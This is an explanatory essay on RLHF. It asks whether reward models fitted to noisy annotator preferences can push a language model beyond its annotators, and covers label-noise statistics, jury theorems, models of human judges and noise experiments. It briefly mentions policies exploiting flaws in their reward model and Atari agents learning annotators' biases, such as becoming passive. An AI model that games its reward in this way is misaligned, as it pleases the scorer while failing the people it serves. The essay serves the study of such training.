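# Can a reward model trained on human preferences take an AI system beyond its annotators' own skill?

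## The claim and the training process behind it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They show people, called annotators, two answers to the same request and ask which one is better. Each recorded choice is called a label. Developers use many thousands of labels to build a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well.

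Some researchers, including the Llama 2 team at Meta, think a policy trained on annotators' choices can learn to write better than any of those annotators. The annotators are usually contract workers. They misread things, get tired, and often know little about the subject, which might seem to limit the policy to about their own level.

Developers in 2026 still collect human comparisons, though they also use comparisons made by AI models and rewards that a program can check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes RLHF on a blend that includes newly collected preference data. The exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

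### From labels to a trained policy

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide the training that follows into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book.

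Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate people. They write good answers to sample requests, and training raises the probability that the model produces those answers, token by token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a slightly different synonym. It also pushes the model to put probability on every human answer in the data, including the careless ones. Liu and colleagues add that for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

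Reward modelling starts from those comparisons. The usual assumption about how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model. Each output has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the labels they collected look as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average:

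$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 annotators will pick A. If the next label is for A, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the scores apart. If it is for B, the loss is 1.31 and training pulls them together. The strength of each adjustment is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for a label for A and 0.73 for a label for B. If 100 annotators judge this pair and 73 pick A, the adjustments cancel, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, and the gap stays at 1. A reward model fitted to conflicting labels therefore settles on a gap that matches the split between annotators, rather than copying any one of them.

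The formula can't identify the cause of the split. The twenty-seven people may have made a mistake or wanted a different kind of summary, and the gap in scores would be the same either way. The labels also don't determine an absolute level of quality, since adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

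In practice the reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a number, so it can score texts that no annotator has seen. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, started their reward models from versions of the chat model so that the two would have the same knowledge. Otherwise, they reasoned, the reward model might favour made-up facts because it couldn't recognise them. They also changed the loss to require a wider gap in scores when annotators had a stronger preference, which the annotators marked on a four-level scale whose lowest level was "negligibly better". Some developers have since moved away from Bradley-Terry scoring. NVIDIA's engineers, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), train a generative reward model, which is a language model that gives its verdict as text. They cite several studies in which such models generalise better and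 reduce the risk that the policy exploits flaws in its reward.

Policy optimisation is the step that changes the writer. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Nobody supplies a model answer at this point. Left to itself, the policy could wander off into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the supervised model:

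$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the supervised model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, an answer that is a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the supervised model loses about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

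### A running example: summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, used posts from Reddit, where writers often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. In one, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day.

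The researchers defined the task as producing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. The best summary was the one that, in their judgement, most faithfully conveyed the post to someone who reads only the summary. They could not compare all the summaries themselves, so they hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and trained them to agree with the researchers. Of the 21 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 57% gave an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification.

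For each post, an annotator received two summaries. These could come from the current policy, the supervised model it started from, other baseline models, or the person who had written the post. The annotator first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss. The annotator then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The written instructions ranked capturing the essence of the post first, then clarity and accuracy, and style last, but gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another.

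Most pairs went to a single annotator, because the researchers preferred labeling more pairs to collecting more opinions on each one. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. They discussed hard cases with the annotators in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Annotators answered on the nine-point scale, but the loss function used only which summary the annotator preferred.

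The models followed the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team first fine-tuned them on the Reddit writers' own summaries. The reward model and the policy both started from this supervised model. The team then trained the policy over a million summaries to earn higher scores from the reward model. To measure success, annotators compared the policy's summaries with the Reddit writers'.

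That last choice of baseline matters for any claim about exceeding annotators. Reddit users wrote the human summaries for other Reddit users, while the annotators' job was to compare summaries, so beating the Reddit users' summaries is little direct evidence about how well the annotators write. Tom Cunningham raises a related doubt in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), an essay he wrote while at the Integrity Institute. He notes that the raters had explicit criteria, which the writers had, as far as he could tell, no incentive to meet. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge part of the gap, saying their labelling was so expensive that they could not also pay for an equal amount of high-quality human writing to train a rival model on.

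### The claim in the Llama 2 paper

Three years later, Touvron and colleagues made a general case for RLHF under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision". At the start of the project, many of them had preferred written examples, which carry more information per item than a choice between two answers. They stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. When they reviewed 180 of them by hand, they found that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often competitive with the annotators'. They focused on comparisons instead and collected more than a million.

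Touvron and colleagues argue that even skilled annotators differ a good deal in how they write, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learns the whole range, including the bad answers. Its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, so the reward model soon learns to give low scores to the worst outputs, and training removes them. The policy also sometimes writes in a way that even the best annotator would not have thought of. Annotators can still recognise that the result is good, much as people who cannot paint can appreciate and criticise a painting. Touvron and colleagues conclude that where language models now write better than human annotators, RLHF is fundamentally the reason.

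Taken apart, this rests on three premises:

1. A reward model fitted to many annotators' labels judges outputs better than one annotator does.
2. People can judge work that they could not have produced.
3. Optimising the policy against the reward model turns better judging into better output.

The claim rests on three assumptions that can fail separately: people judge better than they write, pooling their labels makes the reward model more accurate than a typical annotator, and optimisation turns that accuracy into better writing. If only pooling fails, the policy can still learn to write better than the annotators, but only in qualities they are able to notice. If pooling works but people judge no better than they write, the policy improves only by removing their slips, and the gains run out once the slips are gone. If optimisation fails, even an accurate reward model won't improve the policy.

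The passage offers little direct evidence. Touvron and colleagues cite a plot in which the worst answers gradually disappear over successive versions of the model, and two outside studies in which language models surpassed human annotators on certain tasks. They only "posit" the causal conclusion, and they did not test it by spending the same money and effort on written examples and comparing the results. The summarisation study lacks that comparison too.

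Cunningham argues that even a model trained purely to copy people can outdo them in several ways. If different people give different answers to the same question, a model that always gives the average answer is less noisy than they are. And since people tend to write about what they know, a model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, which no single contributor could. For the same reason, it will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On his account, RLHF adds access to tacit knowledge, which people use to make judgements but can't spell out, because it trains the model on how people rate answers rather than how they write them.

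### Better than which human?

"Beyond human" can mean several things, and Cunningham sets out four, each a bar that an AI's average squared error has to match or beat. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question and $\hat{a}_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$, with $E$ standing for the average over questions. His four bars, in slightly tidied notation, are:

| His name | The human error to match or beat | Formula |
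|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a - \hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | The error of everyone's averaged answer | $E[(a - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | The error of the best person | $\min_i E[(a - \hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | The error of the best person on each question | $E[\min_i (a - \hat{a}_i)^2]$ |

An invented case shows how far apart these can be. Three annotators grade two summaries out of 100, and somebody knows the true grades.

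| | Error on summary 1 | Error on summary 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | +1 | +8 | 32.5 |
| Annotator B | −3 | +1 | 5 |
| Annotator C | −4 | −3 | 12.5 |
| Average of the three grades | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Closest grade on each summary | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The average person's error is 16.7, so an AI with an error of 10 is "superhuman" in the weak sense, even though annotator B is twice as good as the AI. The AI would have to reduce its error to 5 to count as strong, 4 to count as medium, and 1 to count as super-strong.

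Cunningham notes that nobody can rank the medium and strong bars in general, and a small change to the table shows why. If all three annotators graded 2 points too generously on top of their existing errors, the averaged grade would have an error of 8, and the best annotator, now C, would have an error of 2.5. This shared bias makes the best annotator the harder standard to beat, whereas the average was harder to beat when the annotators' errors pointed in different directions.

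An AI that grades essays as the average examiner would, but more consistently, passes the weak bar. To pass the medium bar, it needs more than a plain average of examiners' grades, such as a way of giving reliable examiners more weight. Cunningham illustrates the strong bar with a model that looks for tumours in scans. It learns from a paediatric radiologist's labels on children's scans and a veterinary radiologist's labels on animals' scans, and could beat each of them over the full mix of scans. To pass the super-strong bar, it would have to beat the paediatric radiologist on children's scans and the veterinary radiologist on animals' scans. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily pass the first three bars by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that the super-strong bar requires something more, such as tacit knowledge or filling gaps between what different people know. A possible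 example is translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, though he knew of no explicit confirmation that a model had done this.

The super-strong bar has a problem when the question is a choice between two outputs. If ten annotators each toss a coin, at least one of them picks the better output 99.9% of the time, and the formula, read literally, credits the group for that luck. It is more sensible to take the bar as referring to the person who could be relied on for that kind of question, such as the radiologist with the right speciality.

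In RLHF, all four bars apply to both judging and writing. A reward model might judge better than the average annotator while the policy trained on it writes better than the best one, or the other way round. When Touvron and colleagues describe answers that even the best annotators might not have found, they mean writing at the strong bar or above. Their remark that people are more consistent when they compare answers is about judging, and by itself it doesn't meet any of the bars.

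### Consistent and correct are different things

A Bradley-Terry reward model is very consistent. It gives the same summary the same score every time, while a tired annotator might not. But a more consistent judge can be less accurate. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two summaries, and the longer one is better in 55 pairs out of 100. This judge agrees with itself 100% of the time, but its judge accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better output, is 55%. A person who is right 75% of the time and makes errors at random would repeat only 62.5% of their choices (0.75² + 0.25²) if shown the same pairs again with no memory of the first round. The example is realistic, since Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that get into preference data.

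The same caution applies to agreement between people. Two annotators may make the same choice because both recognized the better summary, or because both believed the same fluent but false sentence. An agreement rate counts both cases the same way. A reward model fitted to both annotators' labels will average out the mistakes that only one of them makes, but it will reproduce the mistakes they share.

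Measuring accuracy requires someone to decide what the right answer is. The summarisation study used the researchers' own judgement as the standard, which is explicit but still human. Cunningham argues that some tasks have no standard other than human judgement. A sentence means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, and the official answer in content moderation is a majority vote of paid raters or the considered view of a senior employee. An AI can outperform individual people at such a task by being more consistent, but it can't surpass the standard itself, because what people think defines the right answer.

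The quality of a summary depends partly on facts and partly on readers' preferences. The trained policy's summary of the beach post mentions that the date is tomorrow, which anyone can check against the post. It also uses some of its few words to say that the writer is nervous and excited, and whether that deserves the space is for its readers to judge.

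## How pooling many noisy labels produces a steadier judge

Suppose one of two summaries is better by an agreed standard because the other gets the date of an event wrong. Each annotator picks the better one 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If three annotators vote, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each annotator alone.

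The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes the majority more accurate, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

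| Each annotator's accuracy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

A majority vote of eleven annotators who are each right 55% of the time is still less accurate than one annotator who is right 70% of the time. The annotators' independence matters as much as their accuracy, because voting doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

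Averaging can also improve estimates of a quantity. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, recall Francis Galton's account of a competition in England to guess the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. They treat a label similarly, as an unbiased draw from the preferences of everyone who uses the language. The comparison only partly works, because the ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's guess, while the labels estimate the share of the population that prefers one output. A large random sample will get close to that share whether or not the population prefers the better output. Contract annotators also aren't a random sample of the population.

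Their paper also explains how each label could carry more information. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If labels can only be 1 (for A) or 0 (for B), they average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.16. Now suppose annotators can also answer "same", which counts as 0.5, and 60% answer "A" while 40% answer "same". The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06, so about three eighths as many labels give the same precision. In the paper's experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models. The summarisation researchers trained only on which summary the annotator preferred, so they may have needed more labels than a finer scale would have required.

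### One label per pair

In the summarisation study most pairs had a single annotator, so there was no vote to count. The averaging happens when developers fit the reward model. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a score that is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\eta^\top[\phi(x, A) - \phi(x, B)]\big)$$

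Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers, called features, that the language model computes from the request and the answer (8,192 of them in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and $\eta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A label on one pair changes the weights that determine every other answer's score.

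Suppose 400 posts about upcoming events each have two summaries that differ only in whether they give the date, and the one with the date is better. Each pair goes to one annotator, who is right 70% of the time, so about 280 labels favour the summary with the date and 120 favour the other. A reward model with a single weight for "gives the date" fits these labels best when the weight is 0.85, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is about 0.7. It then scores the summary with the date higher in all 400 pairs, including the 120 or so that annotators got wrong. The weight would have the wrong sign only if more than 200 labels were wrong, which is almost nine standard deviations above the expected 120. Even with 25 labels, the weight would have the right sign 98% of the time.

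Real outputs differ in thousands of ways at once, so many weights could account for each label, and the model needs far more labels. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights. Pooling also relies on each feature mattering about as much in one pair as in another. If the date is essential in a post about a deadline and useless in a post about a break-up, a single weight for dates averages two different effects.

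### What random flips do to a preference

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator who makes no slip prefers A to B. Now suppose each label flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair and whoever the annotator. A recorded label for A is either an unflipped preference for A or a flipped preference for B, so the observed probability is:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead over an even split:

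$$\tilde p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If annotators would choose A 80% of the time without slips, and slips flip a quarter of the labels ($e = 0.25$), then 65% of the recorded labels go to A. A's share drops from 30 points above half to 15, but A keeps its majority as long as $e$ is below one half. At one half, the labels carry no information, and above it, the reward model learns to score the worse output higher.

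A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The random variation in a share of votes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Halving the lead means the variation has to halve as well, which takes four times as many labels. In general the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$:

| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
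| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove a more general version of the first formula for classifiers, where the flip rate may depend on which answer is correct. They also derive an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained on noisy labels. When the flip rates are equal, part of that limit grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$. For simple linear models, the same part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so holding it at its noise-free level again takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

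Their guarantee requires a corrected loss, which differs from the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ as the ordinary losses for a label for A and a label for B, the corrected loss for a label for A is:

$$\tilde\ell_A = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell_A - e\,\ell_B}{1-2e}$$

When A scores 1 point above B, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If the unflipped label would have been for A, three quarters of recorded labels are for A and a quarter for B, so the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss without flips. But most methods of this kind require the flip rates to be known in advance or estimated from clean or repeated labels, as *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out.

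A Bradley-Terry model that isn't corrected for label noise can't exactly reproduce the proportions in noisy labels. Suppose A should score 1 point above B, and B 1 point above C. After 25% of labels flip, the proportions correspond to gaps of 0.47 between A and B, 0.47 between B and C, and 0.80 between A and C. No three scores match all of these gaps, because 0.47 plus 0.47 is 0.94, not 0.80. The best-fitting scores still rank the three correctly, but Natarajan and colleagues warn that minimising an uncorrected loss on noisy labels is not safe in general.

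Flip rates can also differ by direction. Suppose annotators lean towards whichever summary they read first, flipping 30% of the labels that should go to the second summary and only 10% of those that should go to the first. The first summary then gets a share of $0.6p + 0.3$, where $p$ is the share it would get without flips, and wins a majority whenever $p$ is above one third. Developers can fix this by randomizing which summary appears first. Averaged over both orders, each summary gets $0.6p + 0.2$, the same share it would get with a uniform flip rate of 20%.

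With more data, a classifier can tolerate a higher rate of flipped labels. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset, Natarajan and colleagues found that a standard classifier was 90.8% accurate when trained on clean labels and 88.5% accurate when trained with 40% of them flipped. On a heart dataset with only 270 records, their corrected method was 83% accurate at a flip rate of 20% and 57% accurate at 40%. Always giving the more common answer would have been about 56% accurate. By the rough rule above, a 40% flip rate requires nine times as many labels as a 20% rate.

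### Statistical models of human judges

Long before RLHF, psychologists were studying models that outperform the people they imitate. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether anyone could improve an expert's judgements without knowing the right answers. He proposed fitting an equation to the expert's past judgements and using the equation instead. This removes the inconsistency that arises when a bored, tired or distracted expert judges the same case differently on different days.

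He tested this on data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using their scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. He used the diagnoses only afterwards, to check the clinicians and their equations. The table gives the correlation of each with the diagnoses:

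| | Clinicians | Linear models of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the models beat 26 of the 29 clinicians. The models were generally more accurate even when Goldberg built them from a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. The gains were small, though, and none of these correlations is high. A linear equation fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46.

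The last row matters most for reward models because developers also fit them to many people's judgements. The model of the averaged ratings was better than the typical clinician, but slightly worse than the averaged ratings themselves and clearly worse than the best clinician. With correlation in place of squared error, it clears Cunningham's weak bar but misses the medium and strong ones.

Goldberg explains the pattern with the lens-model equation, which treats both the judgements and the truth as functions of the same clues:

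$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and truth.
- $R_e$ measures how well a linear equation can predict the truth from the clues.
- $R_s$ measures how well a linear equation can predict the judge, and psychologists often read it as consistency.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two equations' predictions, so it is high when the judge weighs the clues in the right way.
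- $C$ is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that a linear equation misses.

The model of the judge has an accuracy of $GR_e$. Its advantage over the judge is therefore:

$$GR_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the model's gain from being consistent, and the second is its loss from ignoring the judge's nonlinear knowledge. For Goldberg's typical clinician, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the model is slightly more accurate than the clinician. Averaging all 29 clinicians removed most of their random error and raised $R_s$ to 0.89. The gain fell to about 0.04 while the loss stayed near 0.05, so the model was slightly less accurate than the averaged judgment. By the same logic, a reward model has little random error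 left to remove if a large panel has already voted on each pair.

Dawes collected further examples. In one, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and a linear model of each student judge was more accurate than the judge. He knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of firms correctly on average, and their models 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very skewed financial ratios, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The officers' judgements were the same in both analyses, so the result depended on how the models represented the information.

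Such models may not succeed by distilling an expert's wisdom. Dawes combined graduate applicants' test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their colleges with equal weights, without fitting anything to an expert. The total correlated 0.48 with the ratings that the university's staff later gave the students, whereas the admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 (he could make that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students). He concluded that people know what to look for but are bad at combining it. In another study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but the separate features they had recorded did when combined in a regression.

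Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgement tasks (249 in the 2008 journal version) from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The average accuracy of human judges was 0.55, and that of linear models of those judges was 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the truth was more predictable from the clues, when judges were less consistent, and when judges had less nonlinear knowledge. It was smaller over experienced judges and in tasks where people had to find or infer the clues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth say that their findings on predictability and consistency match Colin Camerer's 1981 analysis of the general conditions under which such models succeed.

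These averages probably make the models look better than they are. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from $GR_e$ rather than testing them on new cases, and they set $C$ to zero where a paper gave no value for it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier meta-analyses for failing to correct properly for measurement error. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of Meehl's data, found that some nonlinear models fitted the clinicians' ratings better than a linear one, so a linear equation leaves out part of how they judged.

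A reward model can capture much more of an annotator's nonlinear knowledge than an equation with 11 weights can, which should reduce the second term. But its flexibility also makes it easier for the model to copy the annotator's slips.

### When the averaging works

Pooling works only if annotators make independent errors and are right more than half the time, and there are enough labels for the flip rate. The model must also be able to express the true standard, as the single weight for dates could when dates always mattered, but have too little capacity or training to reproduce each annotator's mistakes. A reward model that memorised the 400 labels in the dates example would be right on 70% of those pairs, the same as the annotators. Goldberg's equations, with 11 weights, couldn't memorise 861 ratings, but a network with billions of parameters may be able to memorise its labels.

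Even these conditions are not enough if the flip rate varies from pair to pair. The lead on pair $x$ is multiplied by $1-2e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the flip rate for that pair, so the better output keeps its lead only if $e(x)$ is below one half.

Suppose annotators pick the worse summary 10% of the time on 900 pairs of summaries of everyday posts, and 60% of the time on 100 pairs about statistics. Overall, 15% of their labels are wrong. If the error rate were 15% on every pair, a reward model with enough labels could rank all 1,000 pairs correctly. But because the errors are concentrated, a reward model that can recognise the statistics posts learns the wrong preference for them and is right on 90% of pairs, however many labels it gets. A cruder model that can't tell the two groups apart would learn from the pooled labels, 85% of which favour the better summary. If the same qualities make a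 summary good in both groups, it would rank all 1,000 pairs correctly. In this case, extra capacity and extra labels make the model reproduce the annotators' mistakes more precisely, although they usually help.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) concludes more generally that the damage from label noise depends on how the noise is spread over the features. One of its examples is a model that learns to detect cancer from doctors' diagnoses, some of which are wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a generalised loss that could in principle correct for such noise, and that reduces to Natarajan and colleagues' version when the flip rate depends only on the correct answer. But to use the general version, developers would have to know the flip rate for each pair.

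### When some annotators are better than others

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best annotator alone. The most accurate rule weights each vote by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is that annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for the best annotator and 0.41 for each of the others. The four together can't outvote the best annotator, so the panel is right 90% of the time.

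The usual reward-model loss does not weight labels this way. Suppose half the labels come from annotators who flip 5% of their labels and half from annotators who flip 45%. The pooled flip rate is 25%, so by the rough rule each label carries a quarter as much information as a clean one. If the developers dropped the worse half, each remaining label would carry 0.81 times as much information as a clean one, and the smaller dataset would carry about 60% more information than the full one.

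Giving more weight to reliable annotators requires estimating who is reliable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, for clinicians who assess the same patients. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones. It then recomputes the answers with more weight on the people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method needs several people to label the same items, so in the summarisation study it could be used on the shared pool but not on the thousands of pairs with only one label each. It can also go wrong when most annotators share a mistake, because the few who are right then look unreliable.

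*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model of annotators for preference data, in which an annotator either considers a pair carefully or tosses a coin. If the annotator tosses a coin on a share $q$ of pairs, half of those labels flip by chance, so the flip rate is $q/2$. An annotator who tosses a coin on half the pairs has a flip rate of 25%, and their labels are worth a quarter as much as a careful annotator's.

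If developers assign pairs to annotators at random, every kind of pair gets the same mixture of good and bad annotators, so differences between annotators mostly just increase the number of labels needed. But if one careless annotator labels all the statistics posts, the flip rate on statistics will be high, and the careful annotators' labels on other posts may not correct those errors.

*How Humans Help LLMs* argues that checking annotators against an expert works poorly for preferences, since an annotator may disagree with the expert for legitimate reasons. It proposes monitoring annotators' self-consistency instead. This can catch an annotator who chooses at random, but not one who always picks the longer summary.

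## What label noise costs in practice

By the rough rule above, a reward model needs about four times as many labels when a quarter of them are randomly flipped. Researchers test such predictions by flipping a known share of labels they trust and retraining the model. The trusted labels may come from a game's score, a large reward model that stands in for people, or an existing human dataset that the researchers treat as clean.

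Real error rates are harder to determine. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites earlier work that put the noise in crowd workers' choices at 19% to 37%. That range counts every departure from a reference judgement as a mistake, including real disagreement. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels conflict with the true reward on 55% and 60% of pairs in two datasets from a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. Both rates are above the one-half limit.

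### Mistakes in Atari labels

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a reward model trained on at most 6,800 of these comparisons supplied the reward. In most runs the annotator was a program that chose the clip with more points, so the researchers could add mistakes to the labels at any rate.

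The human contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated mistakes at those rates made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so in most pairs neither clip earns any and the label is a tie. The reward model has to use the few remaining labels to learn what earns points, which is probably why errors in them do so much harm.

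The training loss already allowed for some mistakes by replacing the predicted probability $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. This models annotators who answer at random 10% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 5%. It also caps the prediction at 95%, so a single wrong label can't force a very large change in the scores.

The human labels contained systematic biases as well as random mistakes. In Pong and Breakout the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

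### Reward models lose accuracy slowly

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this kind of experiment with language models. He used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs of chatbot conversations, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of them. He then tested the reward models on 8,552 pairs whose labels he left alone. For the smaller of his two models, which has 86 million parameters, accuracy fell as follows:

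| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

With 50% of the labels swapped, the model did no better than chance. Up to 30%, a developer who checked only accuracy might not have noticed a problem. The gaps between scores shrank at much lower noise levels, because random flips narrow a gap long before they reverse it. Swapping 16% of labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it in the larger one, which has 2 billion parameters. Wu notes that production reward models typically have 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether they tolerate still more noise.

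These figures probably understate the damage, because the test labels are noisy too. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators on only about 63% of pairs. Wu infers a noise rate of 10% to 15%, which looks low, because agreement would be about 63% if the researchers and annotators each independently mislabeled a quarter of pairs. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a real two-point fall in accuracy is measured as one point. The swaps also add to the existing mistakes. Swapping 30% of labels when 25% are already wrong makes 40% wrong in total, not 55%, because some swaps correct a wrong label.

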